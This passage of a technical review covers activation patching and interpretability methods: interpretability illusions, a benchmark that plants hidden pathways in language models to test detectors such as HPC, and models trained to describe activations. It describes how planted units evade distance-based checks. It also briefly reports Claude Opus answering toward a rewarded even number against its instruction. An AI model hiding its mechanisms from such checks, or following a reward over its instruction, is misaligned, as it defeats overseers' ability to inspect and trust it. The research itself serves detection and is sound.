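The penalty also improved accuracy on classes that were not used to train the patch. Across 30 training runs, distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on these classes. But the effect was small. With the fitted slope of −0.34, reducing the distance by 0.025 would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. The runs mixed three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may account for part of the correlation.

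Using an average as the target has the same weakness as mean ablation. In the ReLU network, the average A state has a score of zero, so a patch trained to reach it exactly would fail. Grant and colleagues also caution that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller.

### Makelov and Wu on dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had already built a patch that succeeds through an unused pathway. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

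$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$, so that unit is causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it were activated. Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output.

Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The direction combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs also changes $h_2$. The output is then $2\times 2+1=5$, the same as if the experimenter had copied $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch makes the signal seem to be in units that do not carry it.

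Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it had to answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads use the order of the names to pick the right one, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They nevertheless used DAS to find a direction for name order in that MLP's hidden units, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

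The matrix that converts the MLP's 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes don't affect the output. To test for an illusion, they removed the part of the learned direction that lies in this null space. The residual stream has no such null space, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect three important attention heads. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong name, measured in logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities). A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

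| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, while most of the effect in the residual stream remained without that part. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging a signal through the residual stream. They found one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update to a position must pass through it.

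In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects good directions. They apply it to (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the signal in the small network. Removing the null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

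But this loss comes from the vector's length. Patching along a shortened vector multiplies the effect by the square of its length, and the remaining vector has length 0.447, so the effect shrinks to 0.2 of its original size. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that this would strengthen their objection, but the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so none of the effect is lost. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. This network has only one output, so removing the null-space part from any direction that affects the output leaves the same direction. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

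Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about how often researchers would be misled in practice. They treat a direction that changes 4% of answers as a failed search, because they had reached interchange accuracies of around 85% in the Alpaca model. They also note that a relative change in logits can exaggerate an effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the patch lowers it to 50.25%, its preference for that name has halved but its behaviour is practically the same.

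This does not describe the GPT-2 experiment well. The model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7% lowers that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. They think three such components would reliably change the answer.

The second experiment by Makelov, Lange and colleagues is more open to criticism. They made GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for a landmark by training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may just produce the answer it was trained to produce, and would probably not work for other facts. In the 2024 conference version, which adds Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, Makelov, Lange and colleagues write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits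 a small dataset. Overfitting does not explain the name experiment, which they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues consider these directions to be facts about distributed representations, since natural variation need not avoid the null space of later weights. On this view, the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch would change only one. The small network shows how this could work. Patching the three perpendicular directions separately changes the output as follows:

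| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | +4 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +4 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely in GPT-2, because it would require almost exact cancellation in many MLPs and would have to hold even for random weights. Both groups agree that the useful signal is in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS reached 70% interchange accuracy there and 4% in the MLP.

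In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that the addition in the table holds approximately in any network for changes small enough to approximate linearly. Patching a learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. They found that the training objective causes most of the excess. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, standard DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input brought the result close to that effect in fourteen models.

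A higher score alone does not make the learned residual direction in GPT-2 (140.7%) better evidence than the whole residual stream (123.6%). Comparing effect sizes does not catch every illusion, because in the small network the illusory direction changes the output by exactly as much as the whole state does.

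## Planted pathways as a test of patching results

When a patch produces the expected answer in an ordinary language model, the experimenter can't be sure that it worked through the model's usual mechanism. In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to real models. They could then run the same patch with the pathways on and off to see whether the patch's success depended on them.

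### A unit that stays at zero

The simplest pathway is an extra unit in a layer after the patch. It reads the normalised state $\tilde{x}$ that enters the layer's MLP at the last token, and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^{\top}\tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{benchmark prompts}} u^{\top}\tilde{x} + \delta$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1. The threshold $b$ is the largest component along $u$ on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin $\delta$ of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit therefore outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same.

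Suppose the component along $u$ has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 3 on the prompts. With a margin of 0.4, the threshold is 3.4, so a patch that raises the component to 4.4 makes the unit output 1. Liu and Chen scaled the units so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation shifts the logit difference between the two answers by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Because the unit's input is normalised, lengthening the state without changing its direction would not activate the unit.

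Each modified model contained 24 of these units. Half had directions along which natural states vary a lot, so a patch could activate them by moving a state too far in an ordinary direction. The other half had directions along which natural states hardly vary, like the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. Some units also pushed the model towards the answer that normally goes with their direction, so an exaggerated patch would seem to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis.

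Liu and Chen built four families of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output.

| Family | Where the output goes | What is unnatural when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight towards an answer or a random token | A new unit becomes active |
| Hijack | Into one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | Into 64 such neurons | Those neurons' values |
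| In-range | Into 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

### The patches and the labels

The benchmark has two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The models were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across layers, pathway families and random seeds, there were 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

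All the patches changed the residual stream, either at the subject of the sentence or at the last token. Some copied the whole state from a source prompt. Others added the difference between two average states, at up to five times the normal strength. The rest used DAS, which trains a direction so that copying the state along it produces the expected answer. Liu and Chen trained some DAS directions on the unmodified model and applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal size, sometimes mixed with a random direction. They trained others with the planted pathways in place.

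They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions in which states vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the model's own signal lies in the excluded directions, any success must come from something other than that signal.

A patch succeeds if the model gives the source prompt's answer. A wrong-mechanism success is a patch that succeeds only when the planted pathways are switched on. For example, that answer might lead by 2 logits with the pathways on and trail by 1 with them off. If its lead instead fell from 2 logits to 0.5, the patch would still succeed without the pathways, but they would have supplied most of the lead. Liu and Chen call such a patch pathway-dominated.

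Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Misleading patches lay closer to natural states

An obvious way to look for misleading patches is to measure how far the patched state is from natural states. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through neighbouring natural states. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every pathway family.

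Scores below 0.5 mean the ranking was usually backwards. At 0.21, the wrong-mechanism success was closer to natural states than the genuine success in 79% of comparisons. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking push was enough to change the answer when a planted pathway amplified it, while a genuine success often needed a larger push.

Reversing the ranking would not give a reliable detector. On the agreement task, the same distances scored near chance in the Pythia models (0.47 to 0.62). When Liu and Chen searched all patches, including unsuccessful ones, for pathway-dominated cases, local-PCA distance scored 0.53 to 0.84, so in that search larger distances tended to indicate pathway-dominated cases.

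Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* uses to flag patched states, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful patches. Grant and colleagues had proposed a more direct test, which adds only the part of the patched state that lies off the local surface to natural states and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's version scored between 0.23 and 0.87, but it may miss patches that go too far along an ordinary direction, because that excess can lie within the local surface.

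### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. It needs no knowledge of where the pathways are, and works in four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
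2. Run the patched model and note which answer it gives and by how many logits that answer leads.
3. Run the patch again, but force each later neuron into its natural range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the lead has disappeared, and divide by the typical lead on natural prompts.

In symbols,

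$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{natural}}|}$$

where LD is the logit difference between the two answers. If a patched answer leads by 5 logits, trails by 1 after clamping, and natural answers typically lead by 4, then HPC is 6/4 = 1.5. If it still leads by 4.5 after clamping, HPC is only about 0.13.

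The method also works on the small ReLU network that Grant and colleagues used to illustrate hidden pathways. Clamping sets the unit $u_3$ back to zero, its value for every natural state, so the patched state whose score depended on $u_3$ loses that score. Clamping does not affect the other patched state, because it used $u_1$ at a value that also occurs naturally.

A harmless change that later layers ignore has an HPC of zero because there is nothing to clamp. Liu and Chen confirmed this in a small artificial network. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases, then counted false alarms on harmless changes. The distance measures flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless changes, Grant and colleagues' test flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none.

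In the language models, HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed families. These results follow partly from how the test defines success. For the silent family, clamping a unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Hijacked neurons are a somewhat harder test because many are active on natural prompts. A version of HPC that clamped only normally inactive neurons scored 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed families.

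Even a perfect measurement of the pathway's contribution would not always give an AUROC of 1. For example, the pathway might supply 5 logits in one patch, where the answer leads by 8, and 2 logits in another, where the answer leads by 1. HPC would rank the first patch as more suspicious, but only the second is a wrong-mechanism success, because its answer would lose the lead without the pathway.

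### Ordinary values in an unnatural combination

Clamping each neuron separately fails when every neuron stays within its range. Another small example from Grant and colleagues shows why. Its output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs, so they cancel. Copying only $h_2$ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and $y$ changes from 1 to −1. The sign is the expected one, but the patch got it by breaking the cancellation. If 1 and 3 are both ordinary values for $h_1$ and $h_2$, limiting each to its range does nothing to restore it.

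Liu and Chen tried to catch such cases by replacing each later layer's activations with the closest point on a flat surface fitted through 30 similar natural activations, and then clamping. The table compares this method with the other detectors. The "visible" families (silent, hijack and distributed) are those in which single units leave their natural range.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, all families | Clamping, visible families | Clamping, in-range family | Projection and clamping, in-range family |
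|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
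| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helped considerably in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but it barely helped on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen. Only six of the 24 Qwen configurations for the gender task had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, some scores changed by up to 0.21, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. Clamping's advantage over local-PCA distance on the visible families is much more reliable. In the three larger models, it was at least 0.26 for every task, family and random seed.

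### Training finds the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS with a visible pathway in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

In GPT-2, these DAS directions produced the expected answer on 87% to 91% of new gender prompts, and the planted pathways dominated at least 90% of those successes. Wu and colleagues had treated Makelov and colleagues' MLP patch as a failed search because it changed few answers. The benchmark shows that a patch working through a hidden pathway can also change most answers, even on prompts it was not trained on.

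Excessive strength can have the same effect as training. DAS directions from the unmodified model could not have adapted to the planted pathways, which did not exist yet. But when Liu and Chen applied these directions at up to four times the normal size, visible pathways still dominated 31% to 77% of the successes on the gender task. The benchmark's design makes this likely, because many units lie just beyond the natural range in directions that natural states use.

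Restricted DAS succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender prompts when visible pathways were present, and the pathways dominated most of those successes in every model. Without planted pathways, it succeeded on at most 1.3% on average.

Liu and Chen then added a penalty to DAS training in GPT-2. The penalty grows with the distance between the later MLP activations and the natural activations for the intended answer. The table gives the results on the gender task.

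| Training | Pathway family | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | Pathway-dominated without penalty | Pathway-dominated with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS | Silent | 98.0% | 87.0% | 98.5% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary DAS | Hijack | 94.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary DAS | Distributed | 96.0% | 89.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Restricted DAS | Silent | 52.5% | 41.0% | 100% | 100% |
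| Restricted DAS | Hijack | 66.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS | Distributed | 34.5% | 30.0% | 100% | 92.3% |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points and nearly eliminated reliance on the pathways. Ordinary DAS could choose a direction that used the model's own mechanism, and the penalty made that direction the better solution. Restricted DAS could not choose it, so the penalty made success rarer, and the remaining successes still did not use the model's own mechanism.

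### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models, adding the task in which the model must name the person who receives something. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For full patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share of suspicious successes was at most 0.8% on any task in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

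Restricted DAS gave a less uniform result. When Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of prompts in Pythia-6.9B. None of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. This is probably because the model's own signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on the agreement task were suspicious (32%), as were 10 of 71 on the gender task (14%). Excluding the top four directions of variation instead of one gave similar shares. Restricted DAS rarely succeeded in Qwen, so the 49 cases are only about 2% of attempts. All the suspicious cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where full patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced two among 808 successes.

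These patches may have worked through a mechanism that Qwen does not normally use, but Qwen has no planted pathway that could be switched off to confirm this. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence, because later layers may react to the clamped values. The patched states lay 2.5 to 7 times as far from the local surface of natural states as those produced by full patches. The site distances that failed on the benchmark would therefore have given a warning here.

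Liu and Chen ran this check on the models with planted pathways to find out what it could miss. It flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the visible families, but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. The absence of suspicious cases in Pythia-6.9B is therefore good evidence, at least on these tasks, against pathways that push single MLP neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against unnatural combinations. For in-range pathways in that model, the check flagged 0.3% of wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task and none on the agreement task, so it could have missed nearly all such cases among the 2,232.

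The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only about half of the later layers. It leaves out attention, which matters because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that when a learned direction inside the network has a larger effect than the whole state, most of the excess depends on changes in later layers' attention. Some directions had an effect even where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

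### Whether natural pathways look like planted ones

The benchmark can show what a detector misses, but not how often models contain hidden pathways. Liu and Chen chose the number of units, their thresholds and their strength, and training may not produce similar units.

Real models have neurons that resemble the silent family. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection, in which case they are part of the model's normal mechanism. Silent neurons also don't seem to explain the results in Qwen. When Liu and Chen clamped only neurons that are normally inactive, no restricted DAS success in any unmodified model was suspicious. The suspicious patches in Qwen drove ordinary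 neurons outside their usual range, as the hijack and distributed families do.

Liu and Chen measured the "usual" ranges only on the sentence templates that they patched. A value that never occurs in sentences about keys and cabinets may be common in other text. Some of the suspicious activity in Qwen could also occur naturally in such text, and a planted unit that stays at zero on the benchmark might activate on an ordinary web page.

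The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 is a closer natural example, but unlike a planted unit, it has no threshold to cross. Patching the learned direction gave the MLP's output a strong signal about the order of the names, which is barely present on natural prompts. That patch changed the MLP's hidden units. Liu and Chen instead patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such illusions are less likely. The low rates in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute with Wu and colleagues, and they don't measure how often patches inside an MLP mislead.

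## Models that describe injected activations

Researchers can also use activation patching to find out what a vector represents. They put the vector into a prompt that asks for the meaning of a word, and the model writes a description. The patches in the previous two sections had one expected answer, but a vector can have many plausible descriptions. The model may write a different one if the experimenter changes only the vector's length.

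Two methods from 2024 introduced this use of patching: SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, and Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. In Patchscopes, as Jacobi and Niv explain in *Superscopes* (2025), the experimenter runs the model on a source text and stores a hidden state $h$. The experimenter then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "The meaning of X is:", and replaces the state at the placeholder X:

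$$h_X \leftarrow f(h)$$

The function $f$ can leave the state unchanged or apply a learned linear map. The model then completes the prompt as if X were a word with the meaning of the inserted state, even though it has had no training for this task.

### Choosing a scale

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied this method to the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. Such a direction has no natural length, so they had to choose a scale to multiply it by. They put the scaled direction in place of the state at "X" in layer 2 of Gemma 2B and had the model complete the sentence 'The meaning of the word "X" is'.

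The explanations depended heavily on the scale. The model gave many contradictory explanations if the scale was too low. If it was too high, the explanations became generic, such as explaining "X" only as a word or phrase for some specific thing.

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a short vector gives the model too weak a signal. RMSNorm rescales the input to each sublayer, so the signal probably becomes weak only when the next sublayer's much longer output is added to the vector. If the vector is too long, later layers may be unable to add the information they normally compute about a word, which could explain the generic answers.

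Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the scale automatically. Their first measure, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the SAE direction and the state at the last prompt token in layer 16. It shows how much of the direction reaches the start of the answer, but it keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. The second measure is the entropy of the first answer token, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token. Entropy often had a local minimum at scales of 30 to 50, near the best explanations, but its lowest value was usually at a smaller scale, and sometimes at zero. At a scale of zero, the inserted vector is the same for every feature, so entropy can be lowest when the model has no information about the feature.

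They therefore combined the two measures, after normalising both:

$$\text{score}(s) = \alpha\cdot\text{self-similarity}(s) - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}(s)$$

where $s$ is the scale and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the measures. They generated 32 explanations per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and had Llama 70B compare them with existing labels. GPT-3.5 had written those labels after seeing a few texts that strongly activate each feature. Agreement was about 51% when Llama saw all 32 explanations and about 54% when it saw only the three with the highest scores.

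Kharlapenko and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, the model's explanation alone was right in 33 cases and the existing label alone in 9. Under a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. The difference arose partly because the model tended to describe a word's meaning when the feature responded to the word itself. For a feature that responds to words starting with "Char", its explanations included one about gifts (charity) and another about something charming. A prompt that asked the model to repeat "X" exactly worked better for such features.

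### Amplifying weak vectors

Jacobi and Niv found that Patchscopes almost never gave a sensible description of an MLP output on its own. In Superscopes, they multiply the output by a number $\alpha$ before inserting it. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" at layer 5, the model's description was "Chemical Compound" at $\alpha = 3$, "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12.

They attribute the original failures to features too weak for the model to detect. But multiplication strengthens every feature in the vector equally, and the vector replaces the old state, so nothing from that state remains to mask it. A more likely cause is the vector's length. An MLP output is one term in the residual stream and is usually much shorter than the whole sum, so the outputs of later layers soon outweigh it. If it were a tenth as long as the usual states at X, multiplying by $\alpha = 10$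 would match their norm.

Norm matching does not explain all the examples, because amplification also helped with whole hidden states, which already have a normal length when inserted at their own layer. For "Alexander the Great" at layer 4, the original state led to a description of Barack Obama, while the tripled state led to "Ancient Greek king". Tripling the state may help by limiting how much information later layers mix into it from the rest of the prompt.

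Amplifying a vector cannot add information to it, because its direction stays the same. The description can still contain information that the vector lacks, because the model can draw on its own knowledge. A vector that represented only "rock band" and "peppers" might lead the model to mention California. The description would be correct, but it would not show that the MLP at layer 5 had written anything about California.

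Searching for a good $\alpha$ also raises the chance of a lucky match. Jacobi and Niv tried 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, along with values in between. They selected values using a text-similarity score and counted a score above 0.3 as a success. An $\alpha$ of 1 is ordinary Patchscopes, so a search that includes it can't do worse than Patchscopes. If each value had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one of six would pass 47% of the time ($1-0.9^6$). A fairer test would fix $\alpha$ in advance, or run the same search on random vectors and on MLP outputs from unrelated prompts.

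*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides better evidence that a rescaled vector can reveal real content. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning on a particular kind of data. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 web texts. It then inserts each average difference into a Patchscopes prompt, using another language model to choose the scale.

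Training on sequences of numbers had taught one of the fine-tuned models to prefer cats. When the experimenters inserted its activation difference, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely next tokens, although the web texts had nothing to do with cats. They also gave an AI agent such results and text from steered models, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. For identifying the general subject, a grader that knew the answer scored this agent more than twice as high as agents that could only question the models. This test does not depend on whether a description sounds plausible, but the agent's success can't be credited to Patchscopes alone.

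### Training a model to read vectors

Ordinary models never receive a vector from a middle layer near their input, so researchers began training them to handle one. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. The tasks were to answer questions about a hidden instruction to the model, judge whether a statement was true, or predict the words before or after the place the activation came from.

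An oracle's prompt gives the source layer, a placeholder for each activation and a question. For three activations from a film review, it might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the experimenter changes the state $h$ at each placeholder by adding the activation $v$ at the length of $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (80, -60)$, which has length 100. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(4, -3)$. Adding this to $h$ gives the new state, $(7, 1)$. If $v$ were $(0.08, -0.06)$, a thousand times shorter, the result would be the same.

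The relative strength is therefore always 1. If the activation is at right angles to the placeholder's state, as in this example, the state turns by 45 degrees and becomes 41% longer. The same oracle can read activations from different layers, and differences between activations, without a new search for the scale. Karvonen and colleagues used this to repeat the comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. Their oracle did about as well as the earlier method, although they had not trained it on activation differences or done any tuning for the task.

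In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to explain injected SAE directions and tested how much the injection strength matters. They added each direction at a chosen multiple of the average norm of the states at the insertion point. The table shows how often the explanations agreed with reference labels for features not in the training data. The angles are calculated assuming that the direction is at right angles to the state.

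| Relative strength | Turn | Agreement with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 18.9% |
| 0.10 | 5.7° | 50.6% |
| 0.20 | 11° | 52.3% |
| 0.30 | 17° | 52.8% |
| 0.60 | 31° | 53.6% |
| 1.00 | 45° | 52.7% |

Injection strength made little difference between 0.1 and 1. Even with a turn of only about half a degree, the trained model matched nearly a fifth of the labels, up from 1.6% before training. Meng and colleagues trained a separate model at each strength, so the table shows that training can work at many strengths, but not that a model trained at one strength would work at another.

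They also reversed some directions while keeping the strength the same. For one feature, the explanation changed from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan", and for another from "recent events and time" to "dates and years". In these selected examples, the model responded to the direction's sign as well as its axis.

### Norm growth under replacement

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's state, as Pan and colleagues did. During training, the norms of the states at the placeholder positions became abnormally large before the point of insertion. They grew 20-fold when the insertion came after the first layer (layer 0) and 100,000-fold when it came after the second (layer 1). This happened in all the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, and they switched to norm-matched addition to fix it.

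The paper doesn't explain why the placeholder's norm grew, but replacement may be part of the cause. Replacement discards the placeholder's state, so that state cannot affect the later computation at its own position. Training therefore puts little pressure on its norm to stay in the usual range. This would explain why the norm could drift, but not why it grew so much.

Training would favor a longer placeholder state more strongly if the experimenters had rescaled the inserted vector to the norm of the state it replaced. A longer placeholder state would then produce a longer inserted vector, which later layers would change less. Training could therefore make the vector more prominent by lengthening a state that is then replaced. The paper does not say whether the experimenters rescaled the vector, so this is only a possible explanation.

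Replacement can work if the inserted vector has a fixed length. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues normalised each activation, multiplied it by a constant and replaced the layer 0 state with the result. This oracle had 35% accuracy on a test of facts about invented people, compared with about 14% for the open-model oracles. But they also trained all of its weights rather than a small set of added ones, and used a different prompt and different data, so the comparison doesn't show that replacement is better than addition.

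The insertion layer mattered in at least one model. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the activation after the first layer rather than the second gave scores 1% to 11% lower on three tests. In the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, the training loss was about the same for both layers.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an activation oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. A description receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

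The verbaliser receives the activation $h$ in place of a token's input embedding $e$:

$$e \leftarrow \alpha\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ is the same for every activation. With an untrained copy of the original model as the verbaliser, the descriptions were nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the model had never received a middle-layer activation as a token embedding. They first trained the verbaliser to produce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led to each activation. They trained the reconstructor on the same pairs in reverse, and then trained both models with reinforcement learning.

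Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. At 0.7, the typical error is still 55% as long as the error from guessing the average, because the score uses squared lengths ($\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.55$).

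The scale $\alpha$ in the open models is much larger than the norm of a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that this lets the activation pass through the early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The arithmetic of replacement supports this. Suppose each of the 20 sublayers in ten early layers adds an output of length 1, at right angles to the other outputs and to the inserted vector. Their sum has a length of about 4.5, which would turn an inserted vector of length 1 by 77 degrees but one of length 20 by only 13. Excess length usually causes trouble because it keeps later layers from changing the vector enough, but here it limits the changes made by early layers that are not suited to processing it.

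To choose $\alpha$, they trained verbalisers at different scales, once with the correct summaries and once with randomly assigned ones, and kept the scale with the largest gap in final loss. A large gap means the verbaliser gets useful information from the activation, because style and common phrases help equally with both sets of summaries. The best scale was usually close to the 75th percentile of activation norms at the source layer. They describe the verbaliser as meaningfully sensitive to $\alpha$, but did not adjust $\alpha$ again during reinforcement learning and do not report a separate score for each scale. In informal tests, a learned linear map with an offset worked slightly better than a fixed scale.

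Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether they could use the descriptions to change behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the description of its state, changed "reward" to "penalty", and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit did not name the answer, so the description must have captured something about the reward that the model used.

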